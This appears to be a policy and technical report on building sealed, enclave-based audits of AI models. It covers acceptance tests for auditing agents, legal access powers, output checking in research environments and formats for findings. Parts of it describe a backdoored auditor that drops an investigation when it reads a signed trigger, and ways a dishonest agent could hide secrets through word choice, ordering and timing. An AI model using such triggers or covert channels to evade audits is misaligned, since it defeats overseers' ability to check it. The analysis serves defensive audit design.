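If the auditor clears 60 out of 60 clean models, the parties can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 4.9%. One false alarm would raise that limit to 7.7%. To lower the limit to 1%, the auditor would have to clear 299 clean models without a mistake.

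A good auditor can easily fail this test. One with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would have only a 55% chance of clearing all 60 models. If the parties used 93 models and allowed one false alarm, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate would still be 5%, and the same auditor would pass 76% of the time. They should also fix the number of attempts beforehand. An auditor with a 5% false-alarm rate would pass the 60-model test about one time in 22, but would have a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

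The clean models need to differ from one another. Sixty lightly retrained copies of one open model would mostly share whatever sets off a false alarm, so they would amount to far fewer than 60 independent tests. The parties also can't be certain that any model is clean. They can say only that nobody planted a flaw in it and that earlier audits found none, so a person should investigate each alarm before it counts against the auditor.

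The overseer can use the planted-flaw models to check whether someone has rigged the agent. If an agent found 26 flaws in 60 models, its true detection rate would probably be between 32% and 56%. That range is wide, but it is enough to reject an agent that someone had crippled on every subject. The overseer should spread the flaws over many subjects, since a rigged agent might miss flaws in only one.

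Both sides should supply models for testing the agent, because each has a reason to make the test hard. The developer would choose clean models that look suspicious, and the overseer would choose models with subtle flaws. The enclave would mix them and report only the totals, because a developer that learned which flaws the agent had missed would know where to hide one. To test for leaks, the developer could put invented secrets in the test models' documents and check whether any appeared in the findings. Hugenroth and colleagues note that an enclave can also attest to test results, which would tie the scores to the fingerprint.

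One run on each of 120 models would take 15 to 40 days in sequence at the speed of Anthropic's investigator, or at most two days with 20 runs at a time. An overseer in a real audit would probably pool ten runs per model, which would take ten times as long.

Any update to the agent's weights, prompts or tools produces a new fingerprint, which both sides have to approve. Having to test each new version gives them a reason to freeze the agent, but a frozen agent will soon fall behind the models it examines. A faster approval process for security patches to the firmware or operating system would help. The parties could check the new build, run a short comparison with the old one, and sign. A new model or prompt should go through the full test, even if the change is one line long. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that findings expire automatically when their assumptions stop holding. Discovering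 a serious fault in the auditor would also be a good reason to withdraw its earlier clean reports.

### What a fingerprint and a good score leave open

A simpler system shows the limits of a fingerprint. Many AI agents have a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's messages and blocks harmful ones, but users can't tell whether a company runs the one it advertises. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts an agent and an open-source guardrail inside an enclave, which signs a statement that a given reply passed through that guardrail. In the researchers' tests, users could detect a changed line in the guardrail's code, a changed byte in the attestation and a changed reply. But the guardrail can still make mistakes, and a dishonest company can study the public code to find a way past it. The researchers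 therefore warn against advertising proof of a guardrail as proof of safety.

The same limit applies to an audit. The signature shows that this auditor examined that model and produced this finding, but the auditor may still have missed the flaw or been misled by a planted argument. Jin, Duan and colleagues also suggest that anything a company loads after the measurement should be text that can't run as a program. An audit can't fully follow that rule, because the agent has to write and run code during the audit.

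A deliberately rigged auditor is harder to detect than a poor one. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that whoever trains a model can hide a trigger in it that no feasible amount of testing will find. One of their methods uses digital signatures. The trainer keeps a secret key, and the model changes its answer when part of its input carries a valid signature made with that key. Testers without the key would have to forge a signature to find such an input, and cryptographers believe that is infeasible.

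They also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for certain simple models, someone who can read all the weights still can't tell whether there is a trigger. The proof doesn't cover large language models, where a signature check might leave traces that interpretability tools could find, but an overseer can't count on that.

An auditor with such a trigger could pass all 120 acceptance tests, then drop the subject it was investigating in the real audit when it read a signed string in the developer's documents. The developer would need the signing key, so it must have trained the auditor itself or colluded with whoever did. The overseer can make collusion harder by having the developer commit to hashes of the target model and its documents before anyone knows which auditor will examine them. The parties would then draw the auditor at random from a list they had both approved.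 If the developer held the key to one of five auditors on the list, the trick would work one time in five. Paraphrasing everything the auditor reads would also disable the trigger by destroying the signature.

### The precedent of warhead inspection

Arms-control researchers have dealt with the same two worries. An inspector checking a disarmament treaty wants to confirm that a closed container holds a nuclear warhead. The warhead's radiation could show this, but it would also reveal details of the weapon's design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement inside a closed case and shows the inspector only a red or green light. The host has to certify the device, making sure it is safe and gives away no secrets, while the inspector has to authenticate it, making sure it measures what it should and isn't rigged to show green. Neither side wants to rely on a device after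 the other has had it alone.

The United Kingdom and Norway began working together on warhead inspection in 2007. In a 2009 exercise in Norway they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed hosts and the British playing the inspectors. A cobalt-60 source stood in for the plutonium. The collaboration showed that a nuclear-armed state and one without such weapons could design an information barrier together without revealing weapon secrets. The exercise showed that escorted inspectors could follow an object through a sensitive site, using seals to show whether anyone had opened its container. It was harder to establish that the object was a warhead to begin with. A green light from the barrier shows only that an object has the agreed property, and a decoy might have it too.

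One technique from this field would transfer easily. The parties build several identical devices, and the inspector randomly picks one to use and another to take home and dismantle. An overseer could do the same with servers. Software doesn't need random selection, because a hash comparison checks every copy.

The comparison fails for the auditor's weights. An information barrier uses very simple electronics to output the answer to one fixed question. An inspector who took a language model apart would find billions of numbers that don't show how it will behave. A warhead also doesn't react to being inspected, while a target model may recognise the test or try to influence the auditor. The audit is easier in one respect, because the parties can copy the target and repeat a measurement as often as they like.

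Harack and colleagues propose something like a jointly built information barrier on a much larger scale. States would together verify the hardware and code of a data centre, which would then run privacy-preserving computations for all of them. They think a few years of serious effort could make rules about data-centre computing verifiable in this way. The auditing agent would still need acceptance tests.

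### What the law lets an overseer demand

A regulator with legal powers needs less of the developer's consent. In the EU, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the information it has gathered isn't enough to judge whether a company is complying with the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 92*). It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, demand access to the model, and fine a company that refuses.

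Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), that access can include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while the model runs. The Commission can ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, or more. The company may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can make it switch off logging that would track the evaluators' work. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

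A developer facing such a demand cannot veto the auditor. It can submit reasoned objections to an expert's independence, and the Commission may end the appointment if they prove unequivocally that the expert is not independent. The experts' legal duty of confidentiality and their security protocols protect the developer's secrets, and an enclave could add to that protection. The Commission has to specify the technical means of access in each decision, so it could probably name a sealed agent. But a developer that offered only an enclave with a narrow interface might break the rule against constraints.

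The independence rules were written for people and organisations. The Commission considers shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) called the draft criteria weaker than those of the EU's medicines agency, which looks back three years, and its food safety agency, which looks back five. Uuk also objected that experts did not have to declare conflicts of interest, and the final regulation now requires them to. But the criteria don't directly address which AI model an expert's tools run on. An expert with no other ties to the developer might be able to use an agent built on the developer's model, although a paid subscription to that model could count as a contract.

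The EU has only begun to use these powers. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, enforcement was to begin on 2 August, and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts had already met. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures. The requests for information were not findings of wrongdoing. The Commission would normally conduct an evaluation only if the replies were insufficient or pointed to a systemic risk.

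In the United States, the federal government has left the choice of auditor to the companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement of 29 September as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not create a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The accord is one page long, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

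The companies that signed the accord have since agreed to specific dates. After a meeting at the start of December, the White House announced that they would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027, they have also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance.

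OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these evaluators can access unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the researchers responsible, depending on what each evaluation needs. No sealed agent has had this much access. But OpenAI chose the evaluators, and under the agreements an outside overseer who feared a rigged audit would have no say in that choice.

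*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms. It also calls for a non-profit "auditor of auditors", which would be modelled on the American body that oversees accounting firms and would be able to revoke an auditor's accreditation. *A Blueprint for a Secure EU AI Audit Ecosystem* proposes a similar body to certify auditors, who would work with secure computing technology. The audits would start as voluntary pilots and become mandatory once shown to be feasible.

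Such a body could also run the acceptance tests. It could keep a private, regularly refreshed stock of clean and flawed models, test each auditing agent on them, and publish the fingerprints of the agents that passed. Developers and overseers would then need to check only the limits for their own audit, instead of training 120 test models each time.

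## How secure research environments check what leaves them

An auditor that both sides accept still has to get its findings out of the secure environment, and the developer will want someone to check them for secrets. Statistics offices and health services have dealt with a similar problem for years by running trusted research environments, secure computer systems where approved researchers can freely analyse confidential health or tax records but can take out only results that staff have checked. These environments are the closest working precedent for an audit in which the auditor explores in private and releases a few findings.

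*Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* (Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a researcher who receives the age, medication and hospital admissions of 5,000 people. The researcher may publish how much less often people over 60 who take a certain drug go into hospital with heart problems, but no individual's record may leave the environment. Researchers usually work on a remote desktop with no internet access, and the system stops them copying anything to their own computers. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has one of the largest such environments in Britain, which holds more than 140 datasets and supports over 800 projects, according to *SOAR*, a page from DARE UK, a British research programme on sensitive data.

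### The Five Safes

Many of these environments follow a framework called the Five Safes, which grew out of the ONS's own research facility. Elizabeth Green and Felix Ritchie write that its name was the "ONS security model" until the early 2010s, when a researcher from New Zealand suggested the present one. The framework has five layers:

- Safe projects: someone has approved the research as an appropriate use of the data.
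- Safe people: the researchers have training and permission to use the data.
- Safe settings: the system prevents unauthorised use, and data can enter or leave only through approved channels.
- Safe data: the records carry no names and only as much detail as the project needs.
- Safe outputs: staff screen the results before release.

Strong safeguards in one layer can make up for weak ones in another. An environment that vets its researchers closely can give them more detailed records. An organisation that publishes data openly has no control over its readers, so it has to make the data themselves harmless.

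### From request to release

OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English patient records, has published its routine for checking outputs. Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) and OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* describe these steps:

1. The researcher looks at the results inside the secure environment and checks them for anything that could identify a patient.
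2. The researcher fills in a form explaining what each file shows and what protection it already has.
3. The service opens a tracked record of the request and assigns two trained checkers, who examine the files independently.
4. The checkers approve each output, approve it subject to changes, or reject it.
5. The service replies by email, usually within five working days.

*E-Research Institutional Cloud Architecture (ERICA)* describes a system that archives a full copy of every file that enters or leaves and logs who approved it. About two-thirds of the environments that Kavianpour and colleagues studied also keep copies of what they release. Their checkers look for mistakes and for deliberate concealment, such as white text on a white page.

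### One table through the tests

Suppose a researcher working on tax records wants to release this invented table of company profits in one county.

| Industry | Firms | Total profit (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Bakeries | 40 | 12 |
| Quarries | 12 | 50 |
| Shipyards | 4 | 9 |
| All three | 56 | 71 |

The checker first looks for small groups. If three of the four shipyards pooled their figures, they could work out the fourth's profit. The usual protection is to set a minimum count for every cell. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) describes ACRO, a free checking tool that sets the minimum at ten by default, so a figure covering four shipyards fails. Blanking out the shipyards' profit isn't enough, because a reader can recover it by subtracting the other figures from the total (71 − 12 − 50 = 9). The researcher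 would also have to recalculate the total without the shipyards.

The quarries pass the count, but one firm dominates them. Suppose the largest quarry earned £42 million, the next £4 million and the other ten £0.4 million each. The second-largest firm can subtract its own £4 million from the published total of £50 million and conclude that the largest earned at most £46 million, which is within 10% of the true figure.

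Two standard tests detect this. The NK rule requires the largest *N* contributors to account for less than *K*% of the total. ACRO's defaults are *N* = 2 and *K* = 90, and here the top two account for 92%. The p% rule, as Preen and colleagues define it, compares the sum of all but the three largest contributions with the largest one. ACRO requires the sum to be at least 10% of the largest contribution. Here it is £3.6 million, or 8.6% of £42 million, so the quarries fail this test too.

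The researcher could merge the quarries and shipyards into one row, "heavy industry", with 16 firms and a profit of £59 million. If the largest shipyard earned £3 million, the top two firms would account for 78% of the total. The firms below the top three would together earn £10 million, or 24% of the largest firm's profit, so the merged row would pass.

A month later, the largest quarry moves its head office to another county, and the researcher asks to release the same year's table without it. Heavy industry now has 15 firms with a profit of £17 million. This row also passes every test, but anyone who has both tables can subtract one from the other and learn that the quarry's profit was exactly £42 million. Kavianpour and colleagues give a similar example of two releases covering 26 and 27 patients.

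This is a differencing attack, and a checker can catch it only by comparing a new output with earlier ones. ACRO tests each output when the researcher produces it and doesn't compare it with earlier ones. Preen and colleagues say that organisations often lack clear rules for comparing outputs.

Researchers produce too many kinds of statistics for checkers to write a rule for each, so ACRO's developers sort statistics into 14 groups by the risks they share. A histogram, for example, goes through the same tests as a table of counts. Regression coefficients count as safe if the analysis used enough data for the number of quantities it estimated. The developers had not yet settled whether the statistics in two of the groups were safe.

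### Rules and judgement

A rule-based checker applies fixed limits without exceptions. DataSHIELD, a set of tools for analysing data held at several sites, takes this approach. It gives researchers a restricted list of commands and doesn't need a person to review each result.

Fixed rules handle context poorly. A zero in an income table might reveal that nobody in a village earns more than a certain amount, which is information about everyone who lives there. A rule against zeros would block that table, but it would also block one showing that nobody born without a particular organ developed cancer of that organ, which reveals nothing.

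Under principle-based checking, a researcher can ask for an exception to the limits by showing that the output discloses nothing sensitive, that it matters to the research and that the case is unusual. The checker then decides. Kavianpour and colleagues say this approach gives better protection and more useful results, but is harder to standardise, automate and verify.

### How well the checking works

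Most checks are quick. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports that OpenSAFELY received 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022 and answered 49% within two days and 91% within a week. Reviewers timed themselves on 75 requests. About 55% took less than ten minutes and 95% less than half an hour, but the few that took 30 to 40 minutes used almost a third of all the reviewers' time.

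Checking outputs still requires skilled staff, and demand for it is growing. Requests to OpenSAFELY rose from fewer than ten a month in 2021 to more than 40 by late 2022. Two independent reviewers must check every output from the ONS environment. Preen and colleagues quote DARE UK's view that a shortage of checkers is a barrier to expanding these environments. Some operators limit releases or charge heavy users more, and one allowed student projects only two releases each.

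Nobody appears to have published how often checkers approve outputs they should have stopped. An operator could measure this by adding unsafe outputs to the queue, much as the parties to an audit could test an auditor on planted flaws. There is better evidence that environments apply different standards. Of the 22 people Kavianpour and colleagues interviewed, seven reported a minimum group size of five, two a minimum of ten, and eight one that varied by study. A table with a group of seven patients could therefore leave one environment and not another.

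None of the 22 reported a breach serious enough to notify the authorities. In one near miss, a field meant for hospital names contained some private addresses, which researchers saw inside the environment but did not take out. These reports are encouraging, but they date from 2022 and are operators' accounts of their own systems. An operator might also never learn of a leak if nobody outside noticed that an exported table revealed private information. Seven of the interviewees had concerns about their export checks, including human error, screenshots, and logs too poor to show what researchers had done.

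### Software that helps the checkers

SACRO is a larger set of tools built around ACRO. A researcher types an ordinary analysis command with "acro" in front of it, and the software runs the disclosure tests along with the analysis. It marks each output as a pass, a fail or a case for review, and a second program displays the results to the human checker. A pass means only that the output has met the minimum tests. If an output fails, the researcher has to write a reason for an exception, which the software sends to the checker without evaluating it.

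The evaluations so far give little detail about accuracy. The Grampian Data Safe Haven ran the tools on past projects and compared the results with human checkers' decisions. Smith, Albashir and colleagues report in *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)* that the software matched a human checker's accuracy, but they give no figures. The ONS has finished a 14-month trial comparing the software with manual checking, but DARE UK's summary also gives no figures. The UK Data Service's *SOCRATES* describes another pilot, due to end in October 2026.

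Green, whose university developed the tools, also reports that in ordinary use SACRO failed on some older versions of statistical software and did not recognise a common command that prepares data and fits a model in one step. Researchers now have to run the two steps separately. None of the people Kavianpour and colleagues interviewed thought software could yet replace human checkers, though eight said they would be willing to use it as it improved.

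### Trained models, and AI inside the environment

A trained machine-learning model is much harder to check than a table because its weights are a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, and they may contain traces of individual records. In 2022, five of 22 interviewees said their environment let researchers export AI models, eight said it forbade this, and five would consider it. Nine said that checking algorithms and software was very difficult because a dishonest researcher could hide records inside the files.

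The British project GRAIMATTER addressed this gap with recommendations in the *GRAIMATTER Green Paper* (2022). According to DARE UK, the project started from the premise that attacks on a trained model can identify people more easily than attacks on ordinary statistics. The model itself may therefore legally count as personal data. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) presents software that assesses a planned model before training, to avoid wasting computer time on one that staff would reject. The software also attacks the finished model to see what it reveals.

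One common attack, membership inference, tries to guess whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, warn that an attack may fail only because it is weak. Suppose a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand and the checker runs it on 1,000 training records. At least one false flag is likely, and the checker would need to see about four flags before the probability of getting that many by chance fell below 5%. A model that exposed one or two people could easily pass. Brännvall and colleagues want testers to measure what their attacks can detect by trying them on models with known leaks.

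*How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes 28 practical statements that cover a project from design to release, and sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak could do. Finland's health data authority, Findata, has applicants complete a questionnaire about how they built a model and will use it, and attack testing is only one of its many questions. A provider can also keep the model inside the environment and let outsiders send it questions. Brännvall and colleagues note that the provider can shut down such a service if a better attack appears, but nobody can recall released weights.

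Some operators restrict machine-learning methods or the movement of AI models. OpenSAFELY restricts certain machine-learning methods, partly because no team has worked out how to check their outputs. UK LLC, which gives researchers access to linked data from long-running population studies, used to let them ask to bring AI models in but did not let them take any out (UK LLC, 2025). By May 2026, its policy forbade both (UK LLC, 2026). A sealed audit depends on bringing in a pre-trained model, so the current policy would exclude the auditing agent.

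AI systems have begun to do some of the analyst's work. Researchers at University College London, writing for DARE UK, tested models small enough to run on a researcher's own computer, without sending data to a cloud service. The models had to turn raw survey answers into 102 variables ready for analysis, which experienced researchers had already done by hand. The best models succeeded up to 87.9% of the time. Smaller ones more often wrote code that ran normally but gave wrong results, which would also be a danger in an audit. No research environment appears to have let an AI system decide what to release.

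### How much of this an audit could use

Research environments show that people can explore confidential data freely if every result passes through one controlled exit. An audit could adopt the two independent reviewers, the tracked request and the archived copy with little change. Its egress gate should also compare each finding with every earlier release about the same developer, including those from other audits, because two findings that are harmless separately could together reveal a secret. The shortage of checkers would matter much less, since an audit might produce ten findings, and two people spending half an hour each on every finding would do ten hours of work between them.

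The statistical tests would be much less useful for audit findings, because they protect people by hiding each person in a group, and an audit finding is about a single developer. In the Kestrel case, the agent's 400 product comparisons would satisfy any minimum count, but a high count doesn't show that the result contains no trade secrets. No standard test applies to the sentence in the agent's draft that named the layer where the sales feature appeared. To judge that sentence, a checker would have to know what competitors already know. The developer could follow the operators that refuse anything they can't check, and accept findings only in a fixed format.

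Research environments also rely heavily on their researchers' good behaviour. Most require researchers to complete training and sign an agreement, which a senior colleague often signs too. Someone who breaks it can face disciplinary action, lose their job or, in some places, pay a financial penalty. An auditing agent has no career to lose, and although the developer can test it beforehand on invented secrets and the enclave can erase it afterwards, neither replaces a personal penalty for leaking. The gate would therefore have to catch deliberate leaks that research environments mostly deter, including messages an agent could hide in fluent prose through its choice of words.

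Audits also give the data owner a different interest in the result. In a research environment, the hospital or agency that supplied the records may help set the conditions for release and review the outputs. This causes little trouble, because the findings of a heart drug study, for example, seldom reflect badly on the hospital. In an audit, a developer with the same role could block an unwelcome finding by calling it confidential.

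*Operations in Output checking*, which summarises guidelines from a 2024 workshop, advises staff who check outputs to assess the statistics and not the quality of the research. An audit's checkers should likewise consider what a finding gives away, not whether it is fair to the developer. This rule would be hard to enforce if only the developer's staff saw the drafts. But the overseer's staff can't read the drafts, because they would learn any secrets in them.

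The parties could fix the gate's rules in advance, but those rules would block some harmless findings, as a rule against zeros does. Exceptions would require a neutral person to read the drafts and keep them secret, as the staff of research environments do. A developer that refuses human inspectors might refuse this person too.

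## What form the findings take, and how much they give away

An audit's findings are easier to check if they can take only a few forms. In the Kestrel case, the agent's draft described the preference, gave the test counts and named the layer where the sales feature appeared. A gate that passed only "yes" or "no" would have kept the layer secret, but the overseer would not have learned which vendor the model favours, for which users, or how often. The parties have to choose a format before the audit, when neither knows what the agent will find.

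### Five formats, from narrowest to widest

The narrowest format is a yes/no answer to a question that both parties signed in advance, such as whether the target has a hidden objective. An overseer can act on the answer if the parties have already agreed on a consequence, such as delaying the model's release after a "yes". But a "yes" doesn't identify what to fix, and the overseer can't judge whether the agent was right. On the earlier assumptions for pooled runs, about half of the agent's alarms would be false. The developer reveals very little unless the question is designed to extract sensitive information, like the one about camouflage that Harack and colleagues describe.

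A graded score lets the overseer compare versions of a model or hold them all to one threshold. The benchmark protocol by Beresford and colleagues publishes signed results of this kind. A score is hard to interpret without context. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators explain why they developed a test, what aspect of the model it examines and which contexts its results apply to. The parties can write this explanation before the audit starts, so it reveals nothing from inside the enclave.

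The developer's main risk comes from disclosing a series of scores. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that could prove a developer ran evaluations at regular intervals during training, while revealing only the result of each. A competitor who saw all the results would learn how quickly the developer's models improve, even if no single score revealed much.

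A filled template is a form whose blanks are each filled from a fixed list of entries. Here is an invented example for the Kestrel case. A choice among *n* entries carries at most log₂ *n* bits, where a bit is the information in one yes/no answer.

| Blank | Permitted entries | Kestrel entry | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of user affected | 64 kinds | Controls a budget | 6 bits |
| Behaviour | 256 kinds | Favours one vendor | 8 bits |
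| Times seen with those users | 0 to 200 | 136 | 7.7 bits |
| Times seen with other users | 0 to 200 | 62 | 7.7 bits |
| Does the target give its real reason? | Yes or no | No | 1 bit |
| Severity | Four grades | Second | 2 bits |

The whole form carries about 32 bits. The overseer learns what the model does, to whom and how often, which is enough to demand a fix. The form doesn't name the vendor. A field for choosing one of 4,096 well-known companies would add 12 bits, but would help only if Kestrel were on the list.

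The agent can write a short report in restricted language, composing its own sentences from approved words only. The parties might allow 150 words from a list of 2,000 that contains no terms for a model's architecture. The agent could then explain that the model prefers one seller's products when the user can spend money, and that the model hides this when asked. The word list would keep out layer numbers but would be less effective at keeping out ideas, because the agent could describe many training methods in ordinary words.

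The format that reveals the most is a report with evidence that others can reproduce, such as the prompts that trigger the fault. Any customer could repeat the 400 product comparisons on the developer's public service, so the overseer doesn't have to trust the agent, the enclave or the chip vendor. Others can't reproduce findings about unreleased models or evidence from activations, which only the enclave can measure again.

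Prompts that trigger a fault can also help people misuse the model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort the risks of outside access into seven categories, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts:

- model theft;
- capability reconstruction;
- model manipulation;
- jailbreaks and other ways around safeguards;
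- accidental exposure;
- credential compromise;
- access persistence.

Limiting the length of a report helps most against theft. It does less to keep a jailbreak secret, because a jailbreak may fit in one line. The Canadian institute argues for as much transparency as possible but, according to UK AISI's summary of its position, thinks evaluators should withhold jailbreak techniques and hazardous datasets.

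Releasing the prompts also lets the developer train the model to behave on those prompts without fixing the fault. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, reports only summary statistics for this reason. In the Kestrel case, the overseer could release half of the comparisons and keep the rest to check the repair.

### What a length limit protects

A thief would probably accept a copy of the one trillion weights compressed to 8 bits each, which is half the original size but still 8 trillion bits. A 6,000-character report, at 8 bits per character, holds at most 48,000 bits, or six billionths of that copy.

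| Release | Most it can carry | Releases needed to copy the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answer | 1 bit | 8 trillion |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 6.7 bits | 1.2 trillion |
| Template above | 32 bits | About 250 billion |
| 150 words from a list of 2,000 | 1,645 bits | 4.9 billion |
| 6,000-character report | 48,000 bits | 167 million |
| The same report with twenty 500-character prompts | 128,000 bits | 62.5 million |

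Of these formats, a full report with prompts gives away the most, but an overseer who received one every day would still need about 170,000 years to collect the model's weights.

Length limits protect ideas poorly, because an engineer might describe a secret training method in 500 characters, a twelfth of the 6,000-character report. Some secrets are even shorter, and McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of a model's weights can be highly sensitive. A questioner who halves the remaining range each time needs only seven yes/no answers to place a model's size within 10%, anywhere between ten billion and ten trillion parameters.

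In August, OpenAI treated even small details as sensitive after inviting outside researchers to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that, to protect its intellectual property, OpenAI removed quantitative detail about the length of the agents' transcripts and part of the name that one agent had chosen for itself.

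A weekly yes/no answer releases at most 52 bits a year. An honest agent releases less, because the overseer can often predict the answer. If one model in ten has the flaw being tested for, each answer carries an average of 0.47 bits, and repeating the question a week later about an unchanged model adds almost nothing. But 52 answers to 52 different questions could reveal a great deal to a rival. The parties therefore need to sign the questions as well as the format, and the developer should refuse any series of questions that seems to be narrowing down a number.

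### How the egress gate works

The gate could work in four steps:

1. A short program checks the format. It rejects any draft that is too long or contains an entry that isn't on the list.
2. A reviewer, either an AI model or a person, looks for secrets in drafts that contain free text.
3. The developer has a fixed time, say five working days, to mark confidential passages. Whatever it hasn't marked by the deadline goes out.
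4. The enclave signs the finding and releases it with a note of what the developer removed.

The first step should be an ordinary program because it applies the same rules whatever arguments a draft contains. The program also has to control when findings leave. If a weekly answer could leave at any hour of the week, the choice of hour could carry another 7.4 bits, raising the yearly maximum from 52 bits to about 436. The gate should send every answer at the same time each week and make every message the same length.

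An AI reviewer can work inside the enclave and lose its memory afterwards, like the agent. But it reads text that the agent wrote, so a dishonest agent could include an argument for letting the draft through. The parties can limit the damage by having the reviewer answer only "pass" or "block" and by keeping the format check separate. A human reviewer would be harder to fool with planted instructions and might know what competitors already know, but would remember the drafts. The developer's staff are the best judges of what is secret, and they would learn little from the drafts about their model that they weren't entitled to know. The deadline exists because they have an interest in the result.

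Earlier trials didn't need such a gate. In the GPT-2 trial that Beers and Toner describe, for example, the parties approved each computation beforehand and knew what kind of output it would produce.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, an ICML paper, proposes a "governed egress pipeline that bounds extraction risk". The pipeline limits what evaluators can take out, and the paper's interface separately withholds the raw weights.

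Limiting how much data can be exported is a convincing protection for weights, but much less so for architecture or training methods, because some of the signals that make the interface useful also reveal how the developer built the model. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe a similar design by Pour Demain that restricts and monitors exports. Monitoring would help the developer notice an evaluator collecting a secret in small pieces over many audits. The protection offered by the conference paper's interface remains an estimate until someone builds and tests it.

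### Redaction and silence

Evaluators who work without enclaves have already had to decide how much a developer may remove from their reports. SecureBio follows a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations. Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable results. SecureBio also tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

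For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose. They received a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

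METR acknowledges that the process was not designed to provide robust accountability. A company could withdraw unannounced at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell from the published report whether another company took part and left. The companies also removed several details that supported METR's main claims, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, and it admits that needing good relations with the companies influenced such decisions.

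In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and METR paraphrased others, marking each paraphrase. Paraphrasing is a reasonable compromise when readers trust whoever does it, though an agent's exact wording is often the best evidence of what it intended.

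METR could tell readers whether the redactions mattered because its staff had seen the full text. The overseer of a sealed audit hasn't seen it, so the agent could make that judgment instead. It would reread the finding without the redacted passages and answer one fixed question, whether its conclusion would change. The answer would reveal one bit. The parties should also allow redaction only in free text. They have already approved every possible entry in a template, so a developer that wants to remove one after seeing the result is objecting to the result.

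A developer could also suppress a finding by stopping the audit before it finishes, for example by switching off the machine. To keep this from going unnoticed, the parties can announce the audit before it starts and require a signed message on a fixed date, even if the message is only "no result". Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors can presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement can make the refusal itself a procedural violation. Machines also fail by accident, so it seems fair to allow one repeat of the audit before the presumption applies. The message should also give the number of drafts that the gate blocked, in broad bands such as none, one to five, or more than five, because an exact number would give the agent another way to pass information out.

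### Messages hidden in an innocent finding

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent is honest. A dishonest agent could hide a secret in a finding that looks ordinary. Suppose its maker has trained it to use a private code in which "often" means that the developer uses a certain technique and "frequently" means that the developer doesn't. A 6,000-character report has about 1,000 words. If one word in ten has an equally good substitute, the agent can hide about 100 bits without changing the meaning of any sentence. The order in which it lists ten findings can carry another 21.8 bits.

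No reviewer can reliably catch a code hidden in the report, because every version the agent could write is accurate and well written. Having another model paraphrase the report would destroy a code based on wording, but that model might change the meaning or have a dishonest maker of its own. Paraphrasing would also leave intact any code in the figures or the choice of findings.

Only fixed formats limit hidden messages to a useful degree. A length limit on free text still allows 48,000 bits, which is far too many to protect an idea. The template holds about 32 bits, however cleverly the agent encodes a message. The parties can leave the agent fewer choices, for example by having a program in the enclave count the test results and list the findings in alphabetical order. The agent would still decide which true findings to report. It could also lie, but the developer might expose a false entry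 by challenging it.

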